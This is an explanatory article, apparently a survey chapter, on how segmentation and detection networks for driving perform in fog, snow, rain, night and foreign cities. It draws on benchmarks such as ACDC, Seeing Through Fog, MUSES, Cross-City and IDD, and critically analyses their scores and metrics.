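The result shows a German street with roughly the light and colours of a Swiss one in bad weather. A gain of nearly 8 points is rather impressive given that there is no snow on the ground and there are no drops in the air.

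MGCDA, the method built for Dark Zurich, can also use ACDC's clear views. It scored 48.7%, more than FDA, but its gain of 5 points over the unadapted RefineNet (43.7%) was smaller than FDA's. Adapting MGCDA to Dark Zurich instead gave 48.9% on ACDC, slightly more than adapting it to ACDC. GCMA, the older method, reached 53.4% after adaptation to Dark Zurich and gained more than 10 points on snow, although it had not been trained on snow. Dark Zurich was also filmed in Switzerland with a GoPro, so the camera and the streets probably account for part of the gain here too.

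### Comparing two versions of the same scene

The 2023 paper presents a method called CISS that keeps FDA's restyling but adds a comparison the discriminator could not make. Each training image exists in two versions, the original and one restyled to match the other dataset. The buildings, cars and people are identical, so any difference in the network's internal features must come from the style. CISS trains the network to shrink that difference:

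L = ‖φ(I) − φ(I′)‖² / N

Here φ(I) and φ(I′) are the features of the original and restyled images, and N is the number of values in each, so L is the average squared difference between the two sets of features. The features come from the encoder, the first half of the network. Minimizing L should give the second half, which turns features into classes, much the same input whatever the weather. CISS applies this loss to Cityscapes images restyled to look like ACDC and to ACDC images restyled to look like Cityscapes, while also training on ordinary segmentation.

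CISS scores 47.2% on ACDC with the old DeepLabv2 network, only 1.5 points above FDA. It scores 69.6% when built on HRDA, which uses a transformer and works at higher resolution. HRDA alone scores 68.0%, and MIC, another method built on HRDA, reaches 70.4%. The better network and training scheme added over 20 points, while the new comparison in CISS added between one and two points. The adaptation methods of 2021 had weaknesses, but DeepLabv2 caused a large part of the difficulty.

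### Scoring confidence

A driving system should detect which parts of an image are too unclear to label, and ACDC scores this too. Its metric, average uncertainty-aware IoU (AUIoU), extends Dark Zurich's uncertainty-aware IoU, which gives credit for withholding a label on an unreadable pixel. On Dark Zurich, researchers could report the result at the best confidence threshold. AUIoU is instead the mean score across thresholds from 0 to 1.

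Sakaridis and colleagues compared three sources of confidence. The first was a constant 100%, so the network never withheld a prediction and AUIoU equalled ordinary IoU. The second was the softmax score, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. The third was the annotators' invalid mask, which shows how much a network would gain by judging readability perfectly.

| Network | Constant 100% | Softmax | Annotators' mask |
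|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 65.3% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepLabv2 | 55.3% | 54.7% | 58.9% |
| DeepLabv3+ | 70.0% | 67.8% | 73.3% |

Using the network's own confidence made the score worse for all three networks. The researchers conclude that softmax is a poor measure of confidence. But on Dark Zurich, the same kind of confidence raised the score by 2 to 3 points at the best threshold, so the averaging must matter as well.

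If the network labels a readable pixel correctly with a confidence of 0.7, it withholds that label at every threshold above 0.7 and so loses credit at 30% of the thresholds. If it labels an unreadable pixel wrongly with a confidence of 0.4, it earns credit for withholding the label at 60% of them. The gain on the unreadable pixel is larger than the loss on the readable one, but only about 8% of ACDC's labelled pixels are unreadable, so the total loss exceeds the total gain.

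This also means that AUIoU does not reward calibrated confidence. A network that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70% still loses points on readable pixels. To score well, it must report nearly 100% confidence wherever a person could read the image and nearly 0% elsewhere. Training a network to do this directly did not work at first. A network with an extra output trained on the invalid masks scored 52.0%, compared with 53.0% when the researchers ignored that output and used constant confidence.

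Good confidence estimates would help most at night. With the annotators' mask, DeepLabv3+ gains 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and only 1.5 in rain or snow.

### Adding labels to the clear views

The extended version of ACDC includes the clear views in its total of 8,012 images. Its labels are panoptic, meaning every pixel has a class and every car or person also has its own outline. The outlines provide bounding boxes for training and testing detectors. Of the 4,006 clear views, 1,503 have labels.

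With these labels, a network can train on clear Swiss images and then take the test in both clear and bad weather. The jump from Cityscapes to another camera and country no longer gets in the way. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, did this at Bosch as a baseline for their own work on synthetic weather. They used Rein, which adds a small number of trainable parameters to a large pre-trained network and leaves the rest fixed. It had already trained on Cityscapes. Averaged over ten runs, the scores on the validation images were:

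| Further training on | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ACDC images | 78.6% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| Clear and adverse ACDC images | 78.8% | 85.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 62.1% |

Without training on any of ACDC's bad-weather images, this network does as well in rain as in clear weather, loses less than 2 points in snow and scores 5 points higher in fog. Its score drops sharply only at night, by 21 points. Training on labelled night images recovers about 4 of those points. Some of the rest may be impossible to recover, because people can't make out parts of the night images either.

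These results are very different from those of 2021, when snow and fog seemed to cut a network's score by about half. The network is also much better, so comparing the two sets of results can't cleanly separate the effect of weather from everything else. But they agree with the earlier comparison in which DeepLabv2 gained 12.6 points on snow just by training on clear Swiss images instead of Cityscapes. Much of the apparent effect of weather in 2021 probably came from the new camera and new roads, combined with networks that performed badly under any change.

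### Why fog can score higher than clear weather

Fog does not make streets easier to read, so something else must explain the 83.5%. Shapiro and colleagues found the same pattern in object detection, but more extreme. They trained a detector called EVA-02 on all the conditions and scored it with a strict form of average precision that also requires close overlap between predicted and labelled boxes. It reached 53.0% in fog, 47.0% in snow, 36.1% in rain, 32.3% in clear weather and 25.6% at night.

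The clear images have the highest proportion of small labelled objects, and their objects are much smaller on average than those in the bad-weather images. The clear and night images also contain more of the classes that are hard for the detector. The clear images are therefore a harder test, even though visibility is better.

Fog may cause part of this difference by hiding objects from the annotators. In a clear image, a car 150 metres away is small but visible, so the annotator outlines it. In thick fog, the same car may be invisible even in the video, so it gets no label and missing it doesn't lower the detector's score. The fog score therefore covers only the objects that remain visible, although the hidden car would also matter to a driver.

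The traffic also changed between the two drives, and the clear images come from the routes of all four conditions, while the fog images come only from the fog routes. A stricter test would compare each fog image with the labelled clear view of the same place and count only objects above a certain size. It could also include only buildings, road and other fixed things. The labels should now allow such a comparison for part of the dataset, but Shapiro and colleagues don't report one.

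The same order appears with other detectors. Wizwand's *Domain Adaptive Object Detection on ACDC (test)*, a collection of published results, lists DT-G, a method from March 2025, at 68.6% in fog, 56.8% in snow, 39.0% in rain and 36.4% at night. For detection, ACDC is better suited to comparing methods under the same condition than to comparing one method's scores across conditions, so these results don't establish that rain is almost as bad for a detector as darkness.

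### The best scores in 2025

The strongest segmentation networks no longer need to train on ACDC at all:

| Method | What it uses from ACDC | Test mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet (2021) | nothing | 35.3% |
| FDA | unlabelled adverse images | 45.7% |
| HRNet (2021) | labelled adverse images | 75.0% |
| CISS | unlabelled adverse images | 69.6% |
| MIC | unlabelled adverse images | 70.4% |
| CoDA | unlabelled adverse images | 72.6% |
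| Rein | nothing | 77.6% |
| VLTSeg | nothing | 77.9% |
| Shapiro and colleagues | labelled clear images; 20 unlabelled adverse images per condition to match colours | 78.6% |

SoMA has the highest score, 78.8%, on HyperAI's November 2025 leaderboard, *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc*. Shapiro and colleagues list it among the methods that train on unlabelled ACDC images, but its paper's title describes it as domain generalization, which normally means training without them. Refign is built on HRDA and uses the unlabelled clear views to correct the network's labels for the bad-weather views, much as GCMA did for Dark Zurich. It scores 72.1% on the leaderboard, about 4 points more than HRDA alone, so the paired views are still useful to a method of this kind.

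Rein and VLTSeg, trained only on labels from other datasets, beat the HRNet trained on all of ACDC's labels. Their advantage comes from pre-training on huge collections of web images. These probably include snowy and dark streets, so it is hard to know how much Swiss snow differs from what the networks were trained on. Schwonberg and colleagues point out that some of the training images for DINOv2, the pre-trained network that Rein uses, were chosen because they resembled Cityscapes. Rein may therefore draw on far more street scenes than its list of labelled datasets suggests.

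A high score on ACDC is also weak evidence of performance in other countries. The CISS paper took methods adapted to Dark Zurich and tested them on ACDC's 500 night test images and on the 87 usable night images from BDD100K, which come from North America. MIC scores higher than HRDA on the Swiss images (61.7% to 57.1%) but slightly lower on the North American ones (39.6% to 40.2%). CISS leads on both, with 62.1% and 41.8%.

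Geography explains only part of the 20-point difference between the Swiss and American scores. All three methods score zero on train and motorcycle in the American images, probably because a set this small contains almost none of either. Leaving out those two classes would raise CISS from 41.8% to about 47%. Even so, MIC's lead of more than 4 points over HRDA on the Swiss night images disappears on the American night images.

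## Seeing Through Fog and MUSES: detection when camera and LiDAR degrade differently

Dark Zurich and ACDC show how well a network does with a camera alone. LiDAR and radar could supply what the camera misses, as long as they don't fail at the same time as the camera. Researchers can test this with Seeing Through Fog and MUSES, which contain camera, LiDAR and radar recordings from real bad weather.

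### How each sensor fails

A camera depends on light from its surroundings, which is why night was the hardest condition on ACDC. In fog, droplets scatter the light travelling from an object to the lens, so contrast and colour fade with distance. A car 10 metres ahead may look normal while one 80 metres ahead blends into the grey.

LiDAR emits its own light, so darkness barely affects it. It measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. Fog droplets scatter these pulses, and the light that bounces straight back, called backscatter, can register as a point in mid-air. The rest of the pulse is weakened on the way out and again on the way back, so a distant car may return no points. Snowflakes also add false points, water on the road can reflect a pulse like a mirror, and thick snow changes the shape of whatever it covers. Simulations of LiDAR in fog and snow have to reproduce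 these effects.

Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little scattering. But the returns are coarse, and the radar in Seeing Through Fog can only separate directions about 1 degree apart, which is 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, roughly the width of a car.

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) compared the sensors in a fog chamber. When visibility was below 50 metres, the LiDAR's range fell from about 100 metres in clear air to 25 metres, while the radar measurements barely changed.

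Seeing Through Fog also tested a gated camera, which sends out an infrared flash and opens its shutter after a set delay. Light takes about 330 nanoseconds to reach a car 50 metres away and return, but only about 33 to make the same trip to fog 5 metres away. A shutter that opens after 200 nanoseconds misses the glare from the nearby fog but still records the car.

### 10,000 km in northern Europe

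Dense fog is rare, so researchers have to drive a long way to record much of it. For Seeing Through Fog, Bijelic and colleagues drove over 10,000 km in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. Their car carried a stereo camera, two LiDARs, a radar, a gated camera, a thermal camera and a weather station. They labelled every hundredth frame, which gave about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog (visibility below 1 km) and 1,000 in dense fog (below 100 metres). DENSE, the EU project behind the recordings, also provides 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. The dataset has about 100,000 labelled objects, with boxes in 2D and 3D.

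Seeing Through Fog trained its detectors only on clear weather and tested them in other places. The clear and foggy test images come from the same sensors, so a change of camera doesn't complicate the comparison as it does between Cityscapes and ACDC.

### Detectors that have never seen fog

Most of the detectors in the test share one design, SSD, which draws rectangles in the camera image. The researchers projected the LiDAR and radar data into that image. These are the AP scores for cars of moderate difficulty:

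| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 75.8% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Gated camera alone | 62.0% | 69.6% | 66.8% | 61.3% |
| LiDAR alone | 57.3% | 54.8% | 25.2% | 52.3% |
| Radar alone | 8.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| AVOD-FPN (camera and LiDAR) | 58.7% | 52.5% | 26.3% | 51.9% |
| Frustum PointNet (camera and LiDAR) | 75.9% | 76.9% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
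| Fusion SSD (four sensors, combined late) | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.5% | 75.3% |
| Deep Fusion (four sensors) | 80.3% | 81.1% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Deep Entropy Fusion (four sensors) | 85.6% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 83.7% |

LiDAR detection loses more than half its AP in dense fog, falling from 73.5% to 29.0% on easy cars. In light fog and snow, it loses only 2 to 5 points.

Camera detection scores 2.5 points higher in fog than in clear weather, as some networks did on ACDC. Bijelic and colleagues attribute the gain to traffic changing with the weather. If fewer cars are on the road, or drivers leave larger gaps, fewer cars are hidden behind others. The higher score therefore doesn't show that fog is harmless to camera detection. The LiDAR result is more reliable, because LiDAR lost 32 points on the same scenes.

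The test also favours the camera because it scores the position and outline of a rectangle in the image, which a camera records well, but doesn't score distance, LiDAR's main strength. Radar is at the greatest disadvantage. It doesn't measure height, so the researchers copied each return up the full height of the image, which makes it very hard for a detector to draw a tight rectangle around a car. Radar's AP of 8.5% is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is alongside other sensors.

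Adding sensors can make a detector worse. In dense fog, Fusion SSD scores 10 points below the camera-only detector, although it uses the same camera and three more sensors. AVOD-FPN scores almost as low as the LiDAR-only detector. These networks were trained only on clear scenes, where camera and LiDAR nearly always agree, so training did not teach them to handle a car that is visible in the image but has no LiDAR points.

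### Giving each sensor a weight

The fusion methods that Bijelic and colleagues propose try to solve this without any foggy training data. In Deep Fusion, the branches for the four sensors exchange features at several layers, rather than only at the end. Deep Entropy Fusion also measures how much each sensor is recording in each part of the scene. It uses entropy, which for a small patch of the image is

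H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in the patch with value i. If all the pixels are the same grey, H is 0. If half have one value and half another, H is 1. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels that are all different reaches 8, the maximum.

The network turns these entropy values into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies each sensor's features by them. During training, the researchers randomly switched sensors off and set their entropy to zero. The network could therefore learn from clear-weather data to rely less on a sensor that records little, and do the same when fog blocks the LiDAR.

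Entropy is an imperfect guide, since it measures variation rather than useful information. A swarm of false points from snowflakes also varies a lot.

In the table, exchanging features seems to give the most protection against fog. Deep Fusion scores 2 points higher than Fusion SSD in clear weather and 9 points higher in dense fog. Adding entropy gains another 5 points in clear weather and 4 in dense fog, so for these cars it helps about as much in both. For the hardest cars, entropy helps more in bad weather, adding 7 points in snow or rain and fewer than 2 in clear conditions.

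The full method's lead over the camera alone shrinks from 10 points in clear weather to 3 in dense fog. For easy cars in dense fog, the full method scores 87.7% and the camera alone scores 87.9%. The method's main benefit in dense fog is avoiding most of the harm that the failing LiDAR does to other fusion methods.

### LiDAR points in snow and fog

*3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) labels the individual points in 2,076 LiDAR scans from Seeing Through Fog. These labels make it possible to measure which parts of a scan become hard to recognize, which detection scores don't show. The resulting dataset, SemanticSTF, has 694 scans in snow, 637 in dense fog, 631 in light fog and 114 in rain.

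Annotators used the camera images and Google Street View to work out what the points showed. A busy city scene took 4.3 hours on average, and a simpler one, such as a highway, took 1.6 hours. They used an "invalid" class for points they could not identify because of the weather, such as snowflakes or ground under snowdrifts.

Xiao and colleagues trained MinkowskiNet, a network for 3D points, on SemanticKITTI, which has point labels for clear-weather scans from KITTI. It scored 24.4% mIoU on SemanticSTF's validation scans, while an oracle trained on SemanticSTF reached 54.7%:

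| Training data | Dense fog | Light fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 29.5% | 26.0% | 28.4% | 21.4% |
| SemanticSTF (oracle) | 51.9% | 54.6% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

As on ACDC, the weather probably explains only part of the 30-point gap. Xiao and colleagues observe that scans in light fog look much like clear ones, yet the gap in light fog is still 29 points. The car, the sensor's position and the countries also changed, and SemanticSTF has no labelled clear scans to separate their effects from the weather's.

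Dense fog appears easier than light fog only because the averages cover different classes. As Xiao and colleagues report in their supplement, the validation scans in dense fog contain no bicycles or motorcycles, on which the SemanticKITTI network scores zero in light fog. Over the same 17 classes, it scores 29.5% in dense fog and 29.1% in light fog. Dense fog also removes distant points from the scans, so the network is not scored on them.

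Snow has a clearer effect. The network's score for road is 42.1% in snow and 69% to 72% in the other conditions. Its score for terrain is 17.8% in snow and 56.4% in dense fog. Buildings, which snow covers less, score 71.5% in snow, higher than in any other condition.

SemanticKITTI has no "invalid" class, so the comparison with it excludes invalid points from the score. The score therefore doesn't penalize a network for labeling a cloud of snowflakes as a car, even though that error might make a real vehicle brake.

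Success in clear weather was again a poor guide to performance in bad weather. Xiao and colleagues took five networks that all do well on SemanticKITTI and tested them on SemanticSTF, where RandLA-Net scored 25.3% and Cylinder3D 7.3%. When they trained both on SemanticSTF instead, Cylinder3D scored 45.0% on the test scans and RandLA-Net 35.7%.

Their own method, PointDR, randomly drops points from clear scans, adds stray ones and shifts others by a few centimetres. It then trains the network to give points of the same class similar features despite these changes. This raised MinkowskiNet from 24.4% to 28.6%. *Domain-aware Category-level Geometry Learning Segmentation for 3D Point Clouds* (2025) reaches 37.5% with the same kind of network, 1.4 points above the previous best but well short of the oracle.

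### What each extra sensor adds in MUSES

*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues) contains 2,500 labelled scenes from Switzerland. Each has data from an ordinary camera, a LiDAR, a radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images and works well in very bright and very dark scenes. Unlike ACDC, MUSES combines darkness with bad weather. It has 250 night scenes for each of four conditions: clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Another 1,000 scenes show bad weather by day, and 500 show clear weather by day.

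Annotators labelled the camera images rather than the LiDAR points. In fog, 22% of the labelled objects had no LiDAR points and 43% had fewer than ten, so annotators working from LiDAR alone would have missed many of them.

The labels are panoptic, and the score is panoptic quality (PQ):

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of matched segments) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

A segment is a single object, such as a car, or a whole region, such as the road. A predicted segment matches a true one if their IoU exceeds 50%. Suppose that, across a set of images, a network finds six cars with an average IoU of 0.8, misses four and reports two that don't exist. PQ for cars is then 4.8 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 53%.

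Brödermann and colleagues trained the same network, Mask2Former, with different combinations of sensors:

| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8% | 46.5% | 45.4% | 42.2% | 49.4% | 39.4% | 46.9% |
| Camera and event camera | 52.1% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Camera and radar | 52.9% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 46.1% | 52.9% | 44.8% | 51.3% |
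| Camera and LiDAR | 54.2% | 49.9% | 52.2% | 47.6% | 53.7% | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| All four | 55.3% | 50.3% | 53.8% | 47.9% | 54.1% | 49.7% | 53.6% |

LiDAR adds 8.6 points at night, twice its gain by day, because it doesn't need outside light. Among weather conditions, it helps least in fog, where it adds 3.4 points and radar adds almost as much (3.0). Using all four sensors shrinks the gap between day and night from 10 points to 4.4. Most of that improvement comes from LiDAR. Adding the other two sensors to camera and LiDAR raises the overall score by only about one point.

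In MUSES, every extra sensor helped in every condition, even with simple fusion, whereas in Seeing Through Fog, simple fusion did worse than the camera alone in dense fog. The results probably differ because the MUSES networks trained on bad weather and could learn when each sensor is unreliable. The fog in MUSES may also have been thinner. Some of the gain from extra sensors could come from the larger network, since each sensor has its own layers. This might explain part of the 5.4 points that LiDAR adds even in clear weather.

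MUSES probably understates one everyday problem. The researchers gave the camera's window and the LiDAR cover a water-repellent coating and regularly wiped them clean.

### What AP hides about missed objects

AP combines a detector's results over all confidence thresholds, but a car on the road has to use a single threshold. Suppose a detector finds ten cars in clear weather with confidences between 0.6 and 0.9, and fog halves the confidence of every box it proposes. The boxes keep their order, so AP stays the same. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector goes from reporting all ten cars to none.

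Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect on DAWN, a set of 1,027 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. They used the 889 images with clean labels and left the detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged. They aimed to miss at most 20% of objects, but when they chose a single threshold for all weather conditions, the detector missed 25.1% in fog.

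They then chose a separate threshold for each kind of weather, using half of its images and testing on the other half. Their rule takes the highest threshold τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of images used to choose the threshold, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the limit, 20%. The extra terms allow for chance by lowering the average share the detector may miss in the first half to 19.2% with 100 images and 12% with ten. If new images resemble the old ones, the expected share of missed objects in them is at most 20%.

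This worked in all four kinds of weather, with 18.8% to 19.4% of objects missed and 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when it used a threshold chosen on clear days. Lowering the miss rate to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to brake for. For 11% to 18% of objects, the detector proposed no usable box even at the lowest threshold, so changing the threshold could not recover them.

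A car would also need a way to choose the right threshold, and the researchers' attempts to recognize the weather from the camera did not reliably pick out fog. Separate thresholds also did no better than a single one when Taylor and colleagues counted each miss as a fixed number of false alarms and added up the errors.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. For cars at night, YOLO11m has a higher AP than Faster R-CNN, 65.2% against 56.6%. But at the settings used for the reported precision and recall, Faster R-CNN detects 68.5% of the cars and YOLO11m only 60.2%. Faster R-CNN also produces more than four false alarms for every car it detects. Which detector is safer depends on how the rest of the car handles false alarms, which AP doesn't measure.

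A detector can have accurate confidence scores and still miss many pedestrians. YOLO11m's confidence matches its accuracy slightly better at night than on clear days, but the share of pedestrians it finds drops from 55% to 36%. The calibration score covers only the boxes a detector proposes, so a pedestrian with no box doesn't affect it.

### 23 buses and about 14 rainy scans

Mahin and colleagues conclude that fog hardly affects most of their detectors. YOLO11m's mAP even rises slightly, from 68.2% to 68.8%. But the fog images contain only 23 buses, and bus AP counts for a quarter of mAP because there are four classes. Without buses, YOLO11m's mAP falls by 1.5 points. The night images contain 22 trucks, of which all three YOLO detectors found five. The drop of about 90% in truck AP at night is therefore based on very few vehicles, while the drop for pedestrians is much more reliable because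 there are 829 examples.

SemanticSTF has the same weakness. If its 114 rainy scans are spread evenly, the validation set has about 14 of them. Motorcyclists are so rare that even the oracle scores zero on them. ADDA, one of the adaptation methods that Xiao and colleagues tested, improved mIoU by 2 points, and nearly half of that came from motorcyclists.

More data would reduce this problem but would not correct the labels. MUSES shows how much the labels matter. Its annotators worked in two rounds, as ACDC's did, but in the second they also had data from the other sensors. The second round increased the number of labelled objects by about half. The same camera network scored 58.0% PQ on the first set of labels and 46.9% on the second. That 11-point difference is larger than the network's gap between clear weather and snow.

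## A Cityscapes model in Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei

A network trained on Cityscapes can also do badly on a clear day in a city it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues measured this in 2017 in Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei. They took their images from Google Street View instead of driving in the four cities. Street View also keeps older photos of the same places.

The dataset, usually called Cross-City, has two images taken at different times from each of 1,600 random locations per city. Fifteen image-processing experts labelled 100 images per city for testing. The labels cover 13 of the 19 Cityscapes classes, leaving out wall, fence, pole, terrain, truck and train.

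The network, an early convolutional one, scored 64.6% mIoU on Cityscapes and 35% to 39% in the new cities:

| Class | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 77.7% | 69.0% | 81.2% | 77.2% |
| Sidewalk | 21.9% | 31.8% | 26.7% | 20.9% |
| Building | 83.5% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.0% |
| Traffic light | 0.1% | 4.7% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Traffic sign | 10.7% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Vegetation | 78.9% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 60.3% |
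| Sky | 88.1% | 80.8% | 75.7% | 81.4% |
| Person | 21.6% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 10.9% |
| Rider | 10.0% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| Car | 67.2% | 61.2% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| Bus | 30.4% | 38.9% | 19.0% | 32.6% |
| Motorcycle | 6.1% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 15.3% |
| Bicycle | 0.6% | 3.4% | 33.8% | 5.2% |
| Mean | 38.2% | 38.5% | 39.2% | 35.1% |

Chen and colleagues call this a drop of 25–30%, meaning percentage points, which is 39% to 46% of the network's Cityscapes score. They don't state whether that score, 64.6%, covers the same 13 classes. If it covers all 19, the drop on the same classes is probably larger, because wall, fence and truck are among the harder classes on Cityscapes.

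### Shop signs and scooters

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to streets that look different. In Taipei, for example, many buildings have shop signs and the roads have many scooters. Both are uncommon in Frankfurt, which the researchers treat as the home city of Cityscapes. The class scores don't fully fit this explanation. Taipei's building score is higher than Tokyo's, and its motorcycle score, which includes scooters, is the highest of the four cities.

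Shop signs mislabeled as traffic signs may lower the IoU for traffic sign much more than the IoU for building, the class they belong to. Suppose a set of images has 100,000 pixels of building and 1,000 of traffic sign. The network gets 600 of the traffic sign pixels right, but it also labels 5,000 pixels of shop sign as traffic sign. The IoU for building is still about 95%, while the IoU for traffic sign drops from 60% to 600 / 6,000, or 10%.

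Scooters could lower the person score in a similar way. Cityscapes labels someone on a scooter as a rider, so a network that predicts "person" instead loses points on both classes. That would fit Taipei's person score of 10.9%, about half the next lowest. But Chen and colleagues don't report which classes the network confuses, so both explanations are guesses.

### How a class looks and how often it occurs

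A class can look different in a new city, and it can also be more or less common there. A change in frequency alters the score even if the network recognizes the class just as well as before.

Suppose a network recognizes 60% of motorcycle pixels and wrongly labels 0.5% of all other pixels as motorcycle. In a city where motorcycles fill 2,000 of every million pixels, it gets 1,200 right, misses 800 and adds 4,990 false positives, for an IoU of 17%. In a city with ten times as many motorcycle pixels, it gets 12,000 right, misses 8,000 and adds 4,900 false positives. The IoU rises to 48%, although the network's error rates are the same.

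This may be why Taipei has the highest motorcycle score. For bicycles, the network scores 33.8% in Tokyo and at most 5.2% elsewhere. Even after training on labelled images from Rome, it scores only 0.5% there, so the Roman images probably contain hardly any bicycles. Without the bicycle class, Tokyo would drop from first place to third, averaging 39.6%, behind Rome and Rio at 41.4% each and ahead of Taipei at 37.6%.

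Restyling German images to look like Taipei might help a network recognize Taipei's buildings, but it doesn't add scooters to the images. To handle a different mix of scene components, Chen and colleagues compare features within each class and even out the class frequencies, so their method mostly addresses how the classes look.

### Distance from Frankfurt

The network does not consistently lose more accuracy in cities farther from Frankfurt, although Chen and colleagues also see that trend in their results. Rome is about 1,000 km from Frankfurt and the other three cities are more than 9,000 km away, yet the network scores lower in Rome than in Tokyo and Rio.

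A later network fits the claim a little better. Barbato, Michieli and colleagues (2021), in *Road Scenes Segmentation Across Different Domains by Disentangling Latent Representations*, list scores for DeepLabv2, also trained on Cityscapes and not adapted:

| City | Distance from Frankfurt | 2017 network | 2017 network after training on local labels | DeepLabv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1,000 km | 38.2% | 43.8% | 51.0% |
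| Tokyo | 9,300 km | 39.2% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Taipei | 9,400 km | 35.1% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| Rio | 9,600 km | 38.5% | 49.1% | 48.9% |

With DeepLabv2, Rome comes first, but Rio, the farthest city, comes second.

Some cities' images may be harder than others, so comparing each city's score with its oracle is a fairer test. For the oracle, Chen and colleagues trained the 2017 network further on 90 of a city's 100 labelled images, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this until they had tested on all 100. Local labels added 5.6 points in Rome and 9 to 11 in the other cities, so a Cityscapes network may be at less of a disadvantage in Rome. But one city is nearby and the other three are almost equally far away, which is too little to establish a trend with distance. Cityscapes also covers 50 cities, so there is no single place to measure from.

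Distance probably explains little of the loss in Rome. Location made little difference in Cordts and colleagues' test within Cityscapes, whereas the 2017 network lost 26 points in Rome. Street View cameras are mounted on a roof mast, well above the Cityscapes camera, and this difference affects all four cities. Labelled Street View images from a German city would help separate the effect of the camera from that of the city, but Cross-City has none.

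### Using old photos to find static objects

The unlabelled image pairs help adapt the network to each city. Anything that appears in both photos of a place is probably a building, a road or something else that doesn't move. The method uses this as follows:

1. An algorithm matches points between the two photos.
2. Another algorithm divides each image into small regions of similar pixels. A region with more than three matched points counts as static.
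3. In static regions, the method sets the probabilities of movable classes such as car and person to zero and scales up the rest. If the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.5 for car, 0.3 for building and 0.2 for vegetation, the new values are 0 for car, 0.6 for building and 0.4 for vegetation.
4. These corrected predictions serve as pseudo-labels. They tell the method which features from the new city to compare with Cityscapes features of the same class.

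The comparison uses adversarial training, with one discriminator for whole images and one for each class. The whole-image discriminator raised the score by 2.6 points on average, and the class discriminators added another 0.9. Using the static objects added less than a point on average, ranging from 0.2 in Tokyo to 1.1 in Rio.

The full method reached 39.6% to 42.9%. As in the ACDC tests of adversarial training, the score for sky often fell. It went from 80.8% to 69.5% in Rio and from 75.7% to 64.3% in Tokyo. Changing the network helped more than adapting it, since unadapted DeepLabv2 beat the adapted 2017 network in every city. Barbato and colleagues' proposed adaptation method added another 2 to 5 points to DeepLabv2 without using the photo pairs.

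### Indian roads

The India Driving Dataset (IDD) is much larger, with 10,004 labelled images from 182 drives in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, *IDD*, 2018). Before starting, the annotators practised on Cityscapes images until they agreed with more than 95% of the original labels, so a low score is less likely to merely reflect different labelling habits. The camera position still differs, since IDD's camera was on the car's roof, according to *Seamless Scene Segmentation* (2019).

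Varma and colleagues looked at the mistakes of a network that scores 70% on Cityscapes. It often labelled muddy ground beside the road as road, even where driving on it would be unsafe. In Cityscapes, a kerb or barrier usually marks the edge of the road. Heavy shadows and low light also made its predictions much worse.

They then trained one network design on each dataset and compared the results on 16 shared classes, including these:

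| Class | Trained on Cityscapes, tested on Cityscapes | Trained on Cityscapes, tested on IDD | Trained on IDD, tested on IDD | Trained on IDD, tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98% | 72% | 92% | 81% |
| Sidewalk | 84% | 22% | 68% | 26% |
| Building | 92% | 32% | 75% | 77% |
| Person | 81% | 30% | 73% | 74% |
| Bus | 78% | 19% | 78% | 17% |
| Motorcycle | 60% | 47% | 80% | 34% |
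| Bicycle | 76% | 10% | 42% | 55% |
| Mean of 16 classes | 76% | 34% | 70% | 49% |

The Cityscapes network scores 36 points lower than the one trained on Indian labels. Its motorcycle score falls the least of all 16 classes, as expected if motorcycles are far more common in India. Bicycles are clearer evidence that a class's frequency affects its score. The India-trained network scores 42% on bicycles in Indian images, where they are rare, and 55% in Cityscapes, where they are common, though it is very unlikely to have learned to recognize German bicycles better than Indian ones.

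Varma and colleagues point out that the India-trained network transfers better, scoring 49% on Cityscapes, while the Cityscapes-trained network scores 34% on IDD. But Cityscapes is an easier test. Compared with a network trained on the test dataset's own labels, the India-trained network loses 27 points and the Cityscapes-trained network loses 36, a smaller difference. IDD also has more than twice as many training images.

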